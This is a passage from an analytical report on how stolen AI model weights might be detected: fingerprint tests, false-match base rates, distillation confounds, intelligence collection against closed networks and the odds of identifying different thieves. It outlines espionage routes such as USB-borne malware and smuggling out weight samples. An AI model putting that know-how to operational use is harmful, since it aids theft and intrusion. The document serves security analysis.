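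Only six of those 12 pairs gave enough data in all three rounds of testing. Request limits blocked several of the others, and Gemini services often left out the token counts. In one case, no provider met the privacy settings on Chen's account. Four of the six usable pairs were from the same family, and the test recognized two of them. If the two same-family pairs that Chen had to exclude count as misses, it recognized two of six.

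One of the misses was a pair of DeepSeek models, V4 Flash and V4 Pro. The pair had passed in the development round with a score of 0.79, but dated versions scored only 0.43 in the second round. Chen could not tell whether the tokenizer, the hidden instructions or something else had changed. A monitor that tested only one version of each service could easily be misled.

The test made no false matches in the second round, but only two different-family pairs were usable, so the actual false-match rate could be as high as about 66%.

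Chen doesn't claim that the test can identify stolen weights. The test might do better on a stolen copy than on two products from one family, because a copy starts out with the victim's tokenizer. But a shared tokenizer is weak evidence of copied weights, and a provider could report false counts. Token counts are therefore best used to choose which services to test more carefully.

### Why most matches could be false

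A search across many services produces false matches even with a fairly accurate test. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that any given service runs the victim's stolen weights, and that the test recognizes a stolen copy half the time. The chance that a match is correct is

P(stolen, given a match) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the chance before testing, here 0.0001, s is the sensitivity, here 0.5, and f is the false-match rate. The assumptions are illustrative, and the result depends enormously on f:

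| False-match rate | False matches expected among 1,000 services | Chance that a match is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 83% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 98% |

If a fingerprint test wrongly reports a match once in 1,000 tries, 19 out of 20 of its matches would be false. With an error rate of one in a million, nearly all would be correct.

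Nobody could establish a false-match rate of one in a million by testing alone. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, a developer would have to test about three million unrelated models without a single false match, and far fewer independently trained language models exist. The confidence has to come from the design of the test, for instance the use of very unusual secret replies.

Combining two tests can make a match stronger evidence of theft. If each has a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 and they err independently, a service that matches on both has about a 96% chance of running stolen weights. But if each test finds half of stolen copies, requiring a match on both finds only a quarter. Repeating the same test a month later helps much less, because a model that resembles the victim's by accident will probably still resemble it then.

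The monitor can also choose better targets. Suppose an unknown company launches a model as good as the victim's soon after a suspected break-in, and this raises the chance of theft from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A match from the test with a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 would then be correct about 83% of the time. Choosing targets this way can make a match about as reliable as cutting the test's false-match rate to a hundredth would.

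Stolen copies may be in use even if no service matches the fingerprint. A monitoring program that could test half the services on its list and recognized half of the stolen copies it tested would find only a quarter of the stolen copies running on listed services. It would find none of the copies on private servers that the list omits.

### Resemblance through distillation

The calculation so far uses the same false-match rate for every innocent service, but a distilled model is more likely to match than an unrelated one. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 services run models distilled from the victim's, and a behavioral test wrongly matches 5% of those. That would produce five false matches and, if theft is as rare as before, an average of 0.05 correct ones. Even if the test made no errors on the other 900 services, only about 1% of matches would be correct. Researchers therefore need to measure the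 false-match rate on distilled models separately.

The tool-choice data from Wang and colleagues show that a model's behavior sometimes follows the weights it started from and sometimes follows the model that supplied its training data. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model. The R1-Distill models tended to choose tools in similar ways whichever model they had started from, and on average their choices were 2.8 times as far from those of other models as from each other's. The Hermes models also shared a training recipe, but they stayed closer to their various starting models.

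Distillation is common enough to make this a practical concern. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and CNAS cites an estimate that these contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, so one company's models might resemble Claude much more than another's.

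A company's model can resemble an American model even if the company never sent a prompt to the American service. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, other Chinese developers can train on that developer's model.

A developer that finds no distillation campaign in its own logs cannot assume that a lookalike model contains its stolen weights, because the campaign may have run through a cloud provider. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts or replies with the model's developer. The developer may therefore see little or nothing of such a campaign.

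For a monitor without the file, secret prompts are still the best way to separate the two explanations.

### What the September 2026 advisory is based on

The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI is the US government's most detailed public account of what Chinese AI companies have taken from American models. It lists the models each company used and describes how the companies disguised their requests, for example by sending them through gray-market resellers known as "transfer stations".

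The agencies' evidence seems to come mainly from records of traffic to American services. In their section on attribution, they do not explain how they know what they report, and they mention no test of a Chinese model. An American developer, cloud company or reseller could have seen almost everything they describe there in its own records. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the warning signs that the agencies recommend watching for are also account and usage patterns, such as a new account that reaches its usage limit immediately.

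Several details had already appeared in Anthropic's disclosure that February. Both accounts describe DeepSeek asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and MiniMax turning to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic did explain how it had linked accounts to the companies. It used internet addresses, information attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behavior. It traced some of the accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) said that OpenAI and Google had also released information about attacks they had detected on their own services.

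Developers' logs can't account for everything in the advisory. The models that Moonshot allegedly used include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers, in which case OpenAI would have had no record of the prompts. The agencies may have learned of the alleged use from a hosting company or through intelligence work, but they do not say.

The dates also conflict. According to the agencies, DeepSeek drew on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and both of those American models came out in August 2025 or later. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or combined records from different periods. The broad allegation could still be right, but the list is not a reliable record of which model helped to train which.

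The agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

This kind of monitoring would not catch someone running a stolen copy, because they don't need to send the developer any prompts. The advisory shows that American companies can trace foreign use of their own services, but this does little to help them find their models running on services operated by others.

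### Who monitors now

Developers do most of the monitoring, mostly of their own systems. Anthropic lists "behavioral fingerprinting systems" among its defenses, but these detect suspicious patterns in traffic to Claude and do not test whether another company's model contains Claude's weights. A developer may be testing foreign services without saying so, since it would have good reason not to disclose which services it checks or how.

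The companies also share what they find. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes a joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against distillation, coordinated through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Sharing account records could reveal a distillation campaign spread across several developers. The companies could use the same channel to warn each other about suspicious foreign services, but the effort they have announced concerns distillation.

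The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests foreign models directly. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing the abilities, security and political censorship of DeepSeek's models with those of American models. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that a bill introduced in October would have NIST write guidance on distillation.

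Independent researchers come closest to fingerprint monitoring because they test which models commercial services run. They mostly want to know whether customers get the model the seller advertises. Someone looking for stolen weights has to find out whether a service runs a model the seller would never advertise, which usually requires help from the developer they were stolen from.

CAISI's evaluations measure capability, which cannot show where a model came from. Two unrelated models can get the same score, and a stolen copy can score worse than the original if its new owner runs it badly. Even a pattern of strengths that suggests copying may have an innocent explanation. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles, which could mean that they learned from American models or that their developers prioritized those two areas.

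A capability test can still produce a lead, because a sudden jump in scores from a company with little computing power would be a reason to look closer. It also produces many answers to known questions, a lot of them about mathematics and coding, the kind Yang and colleagues used. If CAISI kept the answers from its evaluations, a developer could score them against its own weights without opening an account in China.

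## Intelligence collection and indirect signs of hidden use

Outsiders cannot send prompts to a model on a closed network, so evidence about it has to come from an insider, malware, or something visible that whoever runs the model does. Much of that evidence would support a suspicion but would not allow a fingerprint check.

### What an agency could get out of a closed network

Testimony is the easiest evidence to get. An official might tell a foreign intelligence officer that a ministry is running a stolen American model. The official could be right, but could also be repeating a rumor or have seen a distilled model that calls itself Claude. The officer can't check a fingerprint with only the official's account.

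Documents are harder to dismiss. A user manual or internal memo might name the stolen model, which could convince an agency without any fingerprint. A document might even list the checksum of the weights file, a short code computed from the file's contents that engineers use to confirm that a large file copied correctly. The developer could then compare it with the checksums of its own files. A match would be practically conclusive, but a mismatch would mean little, because changing a single weight changes the checksum.

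A spy would not need to smuggle out the whole weights file either. A thousand weights could be enough, and they take up two kilobytes, about as much as a page of text. Across a thousand pairs of weights, the correlation between unrelated models would usually be within 0.06 of zero, while the correlation between a model and a lightly retrained copy would be close to one. This gap is wide enough that the developer could compare the sample with every position in its own model with little risk of a false match. These figures are calculated and the method is untested, and a thief could defeat it by reordering the weights. The sample would also have to come from the main blocks of weights, because LayerNorm parameters look alike in unrelated models, as the dispute over Solar showed.

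Saved outputs allow only a weak check, though the developer can learn more if a spy also brings out the prompts that produced them. A spy with an account on the closed network could allow a stronger check by entering prompts chosen to test the model. Ten secret prompts would look odd in the thief's logs and could expose the spy, so it would be much safer to ask the 20 ordinary questions that Yang and colleagues' test needs.

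Malware could also send the fingerprint prompts to the model. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight theft, explains how malware reaches a network with no outside connection. It infects an engineer's ordinary computer, copies itself onto a USB stick, and runs when someone plugs the stick into the closed network. Whatever the malware collects leaves on the next stick taken out. Nevo says this has happened many times, most famously with Stuxnet, which destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear facilities. Ten prompts and their replies would easily fit on the stick. But someone would have to write malware that could find and query the model on a network they had probably never seen.

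| What the agency gets | What it permits |
|---|---|
| A person's report | Suspicion only |
| Documents | Suspicion, or a check if they include a checksum of an unaltered file |
| Saved outputs | A weak check |
| Query access | Secret prompts and other behavioral tests |
| A small sample of the weights | Probably a weight comparison, if the thief has not reordered them |
| The whole file | A full weight comparison |

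A genuine sample would prove that somebody outside the developer had the weights, but not that the ministry did, because a third country that had also stolen them could pass off its own copy as one from the ministry.

### Three secrets that took years to come out

No public case shows an agency finding a stolen model this way. The closest comparisons involve other technology, and they suggest how long a state can use what it has taken before anyone can prove it.

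In 1970 the Soviet Union set up a KGB unit to collect Western technology. A few American officials suspected a large program, partly because intelligence officers kept turning up in Soviet trade delegations. Weiss, one of those officials, worked on technology policy at the National Security Council. He recalls in *The Farewell Dossier* that they had only "anecdotal clues" and that the officials in charge of intelligence requirements kept answering that there was no evidence. Proof came in 1981, after 11 years of collection, when Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated the stolen material, gave French intelligence 4,000 documents. They named more than 200 officers and showed that the unit had obtained between two-thirds and three-quarters of what it had been asked to collect.

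The second secret concerned the W-88, the warhead on the American Trident D-5 submarine missile. Chinese nuclear tests between 1992 and 1996 seemed intended to produce smaller, lighter warheads, and officials in Washington argued over whether China had used stolen designs. In 1995 someone approached the CIA outside China with a secret Chinese document containing design information on the W-88. A group that included scientists from the American weapons laboratories recognized the information as American. Only people who knew the original could do this, as with a fingerprint. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the person, for reasons that remain a matter of speculation.

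The date of the loss is uncertain, so nobody can say how long it stayed hidden. An earlier theft of design information on the W-70 warhead, from the same group of laboratories in the late 1970s, was discovered within months.

The third case is Buckeye, a hacking group that CBS News describes as linked to China. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that the group used tools from the Equation Group, the security industry's name for hackers widely believed to be the NSA's. The first attack it identifies was in Hong Kong on March 31, 2016, about a year before the Shadow Brokers released the tool known as DoublePulsar. An hour later, the group used the same exploit against an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec had evidence by September 2018, when it reported one of the underlying flaws to Microsoft, and it published its findings in 2019. Symantec's Eric Chien told CBS News that the hackers had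 used the tools for two years "without anyone noticing".

Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tools from traffic it captured during an Equation Group attack, in which case it wouldn't have needed to break into anything to get them. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar was newer than the leaked one, and Buckeye never used the control software that the Shadow Brokers also released.

| Case | What came to light | How | After how long |
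|---|---|---|---|
| Vetrov | A Soviet program to steal technology | An insider's documents | 11 years |
| W-88 | Chinese knowledge of an American warhead design | A document handed to the CIA | Unknown |
| Buckeye | Use of American hacking tools | Malware from the group's attacks | About two and a half years |

The table includes only cases that became public. A program that is still secret would have a longer delay, but nobody can include it.

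### What a model leaves behind

To use its tools, Buckeye had to put them on other people's computers, where a security company might find them. The Shadow Brokers' leak then gave outsiders something to compare them with. A stolen model, however, can help its holder while staying on the holder's own computers. If the holder uses it to improve a missile design or summarize intercepted calls, the people affected receive nothing they could examine.

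Using a model for hacking or propaganda exposes its output to outsiders, but not the model itself. Malware is often compiled into machine instructions, which removes the comments and most of the names that might reveal an author's style. A phishing email runs to a few hundred words, and someone may have edited or translated it, so a single email would rarely be enough for the output-only tests by Kuditipudi and colleagues.

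An AI agent that spends days inside a network leaves more text, in the form of commands, scripts and notes. If the defenders also capture its traffic with the server that runs the model, they may recover some of the prompts, though encryption would usually prevent this. Recovered prompts would be the best material of this kind, and a developer could score the replies to them against its own weights.

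*Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), from the University of Virginia's national security institute, considers the related problem of determining whether a company has used a proprietary model's outputs. It calls certainty "most likely impossible" because these models' word choice is partly random, but suggests that researchers could build tools to flag likely cases. One proposal is to distill several known models into new ones and measure which language patterns carry over. That would help identify a family of models, but it would not distinguish a stolen copy from the official service, because text from both would have the same patterns.

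The developer's logs might separate the two. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had disrupted a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign that used Claude. Anthropic can do this when attackers use models it hosts. If investigators recovered a long script that scored as Claude's work, and Anthropic found no record of producing it, the script could have come from a private copy of the model. It could also have come from a distilled model, or from a customer using Claude through a cloud company that does not share its records. A missing log entry would therefore be a good reason to investigate further, but weak proof that a private copy exists.

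### Computing, power and people

Large data centers are hard to hide. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), satellites and other methods can still find most sites with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but the search becomes intractable as sites get smaller. Public sources reveal much less. Epoch AI's catalog, which concentrates on the largest sites, covers 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

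A small deployment of a stolen model would not use enough power to stand out in satellite imagery or to a power company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Holding a two-terabyte model in memory takes 25 of these chips, which would draw about 33 kilowatts. Even 100 chips would draw only 130 kilowatts, a thousandth of what the 100,000 chips use.

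So a search for unusual computing would miss a ministry that runs a stolen model for its analysts. It is more likely to detect a state that uses the model for AI research, which may take tens of thousands of chips. But a state with large data centers could reassign some of them, and they would look the same from outside. These projects are also becoming harder to detect by their power use, because chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. In three years, a project of the same size would need only a quarter of the power.

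People may reveal more about hidden use than buildings do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) deals with secret research that would break an international agreement, but several of its methods would suit a search for stolen weights. Agencies could watch for payments to rent chips and for unusual hiring, and interview researchers and people close to them. They could also run sting operations. If an undercover officer posed as a buyer of stolen weights, the seller would have to offer some proof, such as a sample of the file or a session with the model, and either would allow a fingerprint check. A sting might catch a criminal or an insider looking for money, but it would not catch a state service, because the service would not be trying to sell the weights.

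A sudden gain in capability is the sign most likely to attract attention, but it also has the most explanations other than stolen weights. The company may have found a better method, bought more chips or distilled someone else's model. The NSA, CISA and FBI argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek took from American models. By their account, distillation explains much of why the training looked implausibly cheap.

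The W-88 case shows how little a capability can prove about where it came from, even when the theft is not in doubt. China's tests made analysts suspicious, and the document confirmed that China had American design information. Yet the *Intelligence Community Damage Assessment of China's Acquisition of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Information* concluded that the relative contribution of espionage, open sources and China's own work to its progress "cannot be determined".

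### The victim's own logs

The developer's network records are the only source of evidence that does not depend on the thief using the model. They might show an employee's account reading every part of a weights file, or terabytes of data going to an unfamiliar address.

An intruder can make such a transfer much less obvious by copying slowly. Nevo cites the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers linked to Russian intelligence slipped a backdoor into updates for widely used software. About 18,000 organizations installed it, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and the security firm FireEye. The attackers went undetected for about 14 months. A thief with that much time could copy two terabytes at under five gigabytes a day, or about 54 kilobytes a second.

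But free models would probably have overtaken the stolen one by then. To get the whole file within two months, the thief would have to move about 33 gigabytes a day, or less if they compressed it first. Thieves who want a longer lead therefore have to move the data faster, which makes them more likely to show up in the logs.

Insiders are harder to spot because reading the weights may be part of their job. In Nevo's example, 50 employees have full access and each has a 98% chance of being trustworthy, so the chance that at least one is untrustworthy is almost two-thirds. Google's logs recorded Ding's uploads, but nobody looked closely until a tip arrived.

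Logs can also fail to show what an intruder took, even after the intrusion is discovered. Investigators know which networks the SolarWinds attackers entered and that they copied a great deal, but they don't know everything the attackers took. A developer might similarly learn that an intruder had reached the servers holding its weights but never find out whether the intruder took them. If the intruder did, the logs would not show where the model was now running.

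### Was the absence of signs at DeepSeek reassuring?

In April 2025 the University of Virginia's institute considered whether DeepSeek had stolen an American developer's weights. It had "no way to determine" this, but thought theft unlikely because there were no secondary indicators. It did not say what the indicators of theft would be. Elsewhere it named power consumption, materials and staffing, but as ways to tell whether a company was using export-controlled chips.

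Those indicators work poorly for detecting weight theft, because a company that steals a model needs less computing than its results suggest, whereas one that trains on forbidden chips uses more than it admits to. An investigator should look for a good model that the company's known resources cannot explain.

The institute did look for something like this, and that analysis is the best support for its conclusion. DeepSeek said it had used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and the institute calculated that DeepSeek's training methods could have achieved the reported efficiency on that hardware. It also thought DeepSeek had probably used distillation. Because these two explanations were available, DeepSeek's results gave little reason to suspect that it had also stolen weights.

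The absence of warning signs is weaker evidence. The institute wrote that probably only the victim would notice a theft, and if so, outsiders should expect to see nothing whether or not one happened. Suppose the initial chance of theft is 10%, and that outsiders would see warning signs in 30% of thefts and, by coincidence, at 10% of innocent companies. Seeing none would lower the chance of theft only to about 8%. If the signs appeared in 90% of thefts, seeing none would lower it to about 1%. These figures are invented, but 30% seems more realistic than 90% for a model that stays on private servers.

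The same problem arose when China obtained information about the W-88. In 1999, at least four years later, US intelligence agencies still saw no apparent modernization of China's deployed nuclear force as a result, so anyone judging only by what China had deployed would have missed the theft.

The claim that there was "no way to determine" whether weights were stolen also applied more to a university than to the possible victims. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so OpenAI or Anthropic could have compared them with its own. A match would have settled the question, but a mismatch would have cleared only the published models, since a stolen model could still have been producing training data on the company's servers. The institute was probably right that theft was unlikely, but mainly because DeepSeek had cheaper and easier ways to get the same results.

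### How a government might find out

Suppose an American developer has an unusually capable model it hasn't released, and has paused work on it until better safeguards are ready. A foreign service recruits an employee who can reach the weights. The first warning might come from an intercepted conversation in which foreign officials discuss a model they shouldn't know about, or how to get it. It might also come from a security company or one of the employee's colleagues who is worried.

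These warnings are most valuable before the theft, because no government can recall the weights afterward. They also have to reach someone who can act, but an analyst may not know whom to call at the developer, and a senior official may not see why a model that speeds up AI research is a national security problem.

If the warning came too late to prevent the theft, the developer would search its logs for the date and employee identified in the warning, and might confirm the theft within days. The government could then be confident that a foreign service had the weights without checking a fingerprint or having any access to the stolen copy. A fingerprint would become useful later if the government wanted to know which ministry or company was running the model.

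### Why an agency might say nothing

An agency that managed to run a fingerprint check would have strong reasons to keep the result secret. Only a few people may be able to query the model or copy part of its file, so an accusation would lead the thief to look for the source among them. An indictment or a diplomatic protest might also require disclosing evidence that pointed to the source.

The agency could also exploit what it knows. After Vetrov's documents arrived, Weiss proposed to the CIA's director that the United States supply the products on the KGB's shopping list, altered to pass inspection and fail later. By Weiss's account, the program put doctored computer chips into Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and the Soviets never detected it, though he had an interest in calling it a success. Similarly, an agency that knew what a foreign service wanted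 could let it steal a sabotaged AI model, perhaps one with a planted fingerprint, and a public accusation would ruin the plan.

The American government was also slow to talk about the W-88. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2000) dates the first indications that China had obtained W-88 information to 1995, and the public controversy to early 1999. The Department of Energy did not formally declassify that fact until 2006, after it had been widely reported. The department then classified the memo authorizing the declassification and did not review it for release until 2011, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declassification Declassified* (2012).

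Secrecy can also hinder the check, because the agency needs the developer's weights or secret prompts, and asking for them reveals that it has found something to test. An employee who stole the weights might hear about the request and warn whoever now has them. The agency could reduce this risk by collecting prompts and expected answers from every major developer in advance, so it could run a check without telling anyone at the company. The developers would then have to trust the agency to keep them secret.

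## Estimating the chance of a check for each kind of thief

A stolen model may surface by several routes, and the thief's chance of identification differs from route to route. For each route, it is still the chance that the weights surface, times the chance that someone checks, times the chance that the test succeeds. If three routes have chances P₁, P₂ and P₃ and are independent, the thief stays unidentified only by escaping on all of them, so

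P(identified) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)

For example, two routes with chances of 10% and 20% give a combined chance of 28%, slightly less than their sum because both routes may identify the same thief.

### Three thieves over three years

The inputs in the next table are assumptions. Each has a low and a high value and covers the three years after a theft. The state keeps the model for its own staff. The company gets the weights from an insider it has hired. For the company, "surfaces" means exposing the stolen model or a retrained copy, not a distilled model.

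| Thief and route | Weights surface | Someone checks | Test succeeds | Chance for the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, publication | 0.2–2% | 90–99% | 90–99% | 0.2–2% |
| State, public service | 1–10% | 10–50% | 30–80% | 0.03–4% |
| State, foreign intelligence | 1–15% | 50–80% | 50–90% | 0.3–11% |
| Company, publication | 2–10% | 50–95% | 60–95% | 0.6–9% |
| Company, public service | 30–80% | 5–60% | 50–85% | 0.8–41% |
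| Company, police or court seizure | 2–10% | 80–95% | 80–98% | 1–9% |
| Ideological leaker, publication | 80–98% | 90–99% | 95–99% | 68–96% |

The least certain entry is the 5–60% chance that someone checks the company's service. No developer has announced a program that tests foreign services for its own weights, but one may exist. The leaker's chance of publishing is below 100% because the developer might catch the leaker first, or the leaker might get scared and back out.

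Combining the routes gives these results:

| Thief | All inputs low | All inputs high | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.4% | 16% | Whether a foreign agency gets access it can test |
| Company | 2.6% | 51% | Whether anyone tests the service |
| Ideological leaker | 68% | 96% | Whether the leaker publishes |

Starting with every input at its high value and lowering one at a time shows which input matters most for each thief. For the state, it is the agency's chance of access, and cutting that from 15% to 1% lowers the result from 16% to 7%. For the company, it is the chance that someone tests the service, and cutting that from 60% to 5% lowers the result from 51% to 20%. For the leaker, it is the chance of publication, and cutting that from 98% to 80% lowers the result from 96% to 78%. The same three inputs matter most when every input starts low and one at a time is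 raised.

Better fingerprints would hardly help against a state thief. With every other input at its high value, perfect tests on all three routes would raise the chance of identification only from 16% to 18%.

The ranges for the state and the company overlap, so the model doesn't prove that a company is always easier to catch. The ends of each range are also unlikely, since every input would have to be at its lowest or highest at once.

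### When the routes are not independent

The routes probably affect one another. A careless thief is more likely to be exposed on every route, and retraining that destroys a fingerprint can spoil the test on both a service and a seized file. Both effects make the routes tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than if they were independent. But a company may choose between publishing a model and selling access to it, which leaves only one of those routes open. That raises the chance that at least one succeeds, because the two are less likely to succeed together.

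However the routes depend on each other, the combined chance of a check is at least that of the most likely route and at most the sum of the chances for all the routes. With the high inputs, that chance is between 11% and 17% for the state and between 41% and 59% for the company. The dependence therefore matters much less than the inputs.

### Early and late checks

If a stolen model has a 5% chance of surfacing each year, its chance of surfacing within t years is

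1 − 0.95ᵗ

or about 14% over three years and 40% over ten. Nearly two thirds of the three-year figure comes after the first year. If the thief's lead over free models lasts only five months, the chance that the model surfaces during that time is about 2%. The check then takes time too, so the chance of an identification within those five months is lower still.

Assuming a constant yearly chance of exposure also overstates the benefit of waiting, because thieves differ. Suppose half of them have a 10% chance of exposure each year and the other half are never exposed. The average chance is 5% in the first year and about 14% over three years, the same as with a constant 5% yearly chance. Over ten years, however, it is 33% instead of 40%, because the careless thieves tend to be exposed early and those who remain are increasingly the ones who never will be.

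A late check could still support a prosecution or sanctions, alert a developer to a security hole it needs to close, and help a government learn what a rival has been able to do. But it can't undo what the thief has already gained. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) discusses a similar point by the philosopher David Coady, that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, so later exposure doesn't mean that they failed.

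How late a check can come and still be useful depends on what the stolen model is used for. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that newer models reduce the value of stolen weights in a competition between countries, but that a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be. Newer models hardly reduce the danger that someone will use the stolen one to design a weapon, because it can still do whatever it could do on the day of the theft.

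### Grimes's model of leaking secrets

The yearly 5% is only a placeholder. One attempt to base such a figure on evidence comes from the physicist David Robert Grimes, who was interested in whether thousands of people could have faked the moon landings without anyone talking. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gave the chance that a secret comes out within t years as

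L = 1 − exp(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Here N is the number of people who know the secret and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The formula assumes that people leak independently and that one leak is enough to expose the secret. It leaves out discovery by outsiders.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that were exposed. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and calculated the rate per person from that.

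| Secret | People | Years | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which left syphilis patients untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

If 500 people know that a ministry is running a stolen model, the chance that one of them exposes it within five years is about 1% at the lowest rate in the table and about 44% at the highest.

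Grimes used the lowest rate of exposure, to be generous to the conspirators. That makes sense for showing that a conspiracy of 400,000 people would be exposed, since at a higher rate it would only be exposed sooner. It is the wrong choice for estimating how likely a small group is to keep a secret, because the low rate itself makes success look likely. By Grimes's own figures, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure, and a secret about a stolen model may involve far fewer people.

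### Objections to the leak rate

The most serious objection is that Grimes estimated the leak rate from three secrets that all came out. Hagen points out that nobody knows how many similar secrets never did, and Grimes concedes that the estimate may therefore be too high. If ten programs like PRISM had existed and only one had come out within six years, the leak rate would be about a seventh of Grimes's estimate. The chance of a leak within five years from a group of 500 people would then fall from 1% to about 0.15%.

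Correcting the headcount raises the estimate instead. Grimes counted the entire staff of the NSA, but Robbins (2017) objects in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the number who knew about PRISM could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, the rate per person is 100 times as high, and the five-year chance for 500 people rises to about 60%. Two reasonable corrections to one case therefore give anything from 0.15% to 60%, and I don't see how three cases could narrow that range.

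It is also unclear whom to count. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith, who notes that none of the people who exposed the three secrets was a conspirator. Edward Snowden, for instance, found out about the surveillance and objected to it. Hagen replies that they at least worked inside the institutions concerned. For a stolen model, the count would then include any engineer who might notice where the file came from, but not the analysts who use it without knowing it was stolen.

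A leak may not be enough for a fingerprint check, either. In 2006 an AT&T technician, Mark Klein, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Congress got involved, but Hagen says little came of it. Snowden succeeded seven years later because he had documents. A fingerprint check needs more than documents, since an official can describe a stolen model in detail without giving anyone a way to test it. If one leaker in ten brought out something testable, Grimes's 1% would become 0.1%.

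The paper also contained a mathematical mistake, though it doesn't affect these figures. Grimes applied a formula for groups of constant size to groups that shrink as members die. A reader posting as nmrqip noticed in the comment *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016) that some of the resulting curves went down over time, which would mean that an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced tφ with the sum of the yearly rates, φ₁ + φ₂ + …, or an integral if the group changes continuously.

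Kloptdatwel's *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on a Dutch skeptics' site, identifies another error that remains in the corrected version. The expected number of leaks per year should be N × p, but Grimes's φ can never exceed one. The error matters for groups of hundreds of thousands of people, but for 500 people at the highest rate, correcting it only raises the estimate from 44% to 46%.

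The corrected formula is more useful here because a stolen model would probably gain users. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied it to a growing group of researchers. If the number of people who know about a stolen model rises steadily from 500 to 5,000 over five years, the chance of a leak at the lowest rate is about 5%, rather than 1%.

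Even at the highest rate, a small group is unlikely to leak. Fifty people would have between a 0.1% and a 6% chance of a leak in five years. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross, 2022) likewise concludes, without the numbers, that arguments of this kind can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members.

### Would a state theft stay hidden?

The best argument that a state would keep a stolen model hidden is that it could gain a great deal from the model with very few people. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April that China's motives for stealing AI were growing, partly because outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos model and China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. A few dozen specialists could find that out in weeks and then delete the file. Lohn also mentioned that AI companies were holding thousands of newly found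 software vulnerabilities. A state could use a stolen model to find more for itself, and an attack using one need not reveal that a model had found it.

The best counterargument is that a small team can't make full use of a powerful model. Banerjee notes that the weights reveal the model's architecture but little else about how the developer built it, so a thief benefits mainly by running the model. The Cipher Brief predicts that China will put stolen models to military use, as it already does with open American ones. That could spread the model to bases, contractors and research institutes across the country, where people might talk, copy the file or put the model on a badly secured server.

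The disagreement is mostly about how many organizations would hold the model, how careful each would be, and how soon they would get it. To see how much these factors matter, suppose that each year one secretive team has a 0.5% chance of letting the model surface, and each of 20 outside organizations has a 3% chance.

| Who holds the model | Surfaces within one year | Surfaces within three years |
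|---|---|---|
| One team throughout | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| One team for a year, then 20 organizations | 0.5% | 71% |
| 20 organizations throughout | 46% | 84% |

The middle row seems to me the most realistic for a state that wants wide use, because the state would need time to adapt the model and would want to benefit from using it in secret first. If so, both sides are partly right. The theft would stay hidden while the model was most valuable, and the model would probably surface after free models had caught up. Even then, somebody would have to check it for the fingerprint, and people would have little reason to check an old model that performs no better than a free one.

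### What to conclude from an unsuccessful search

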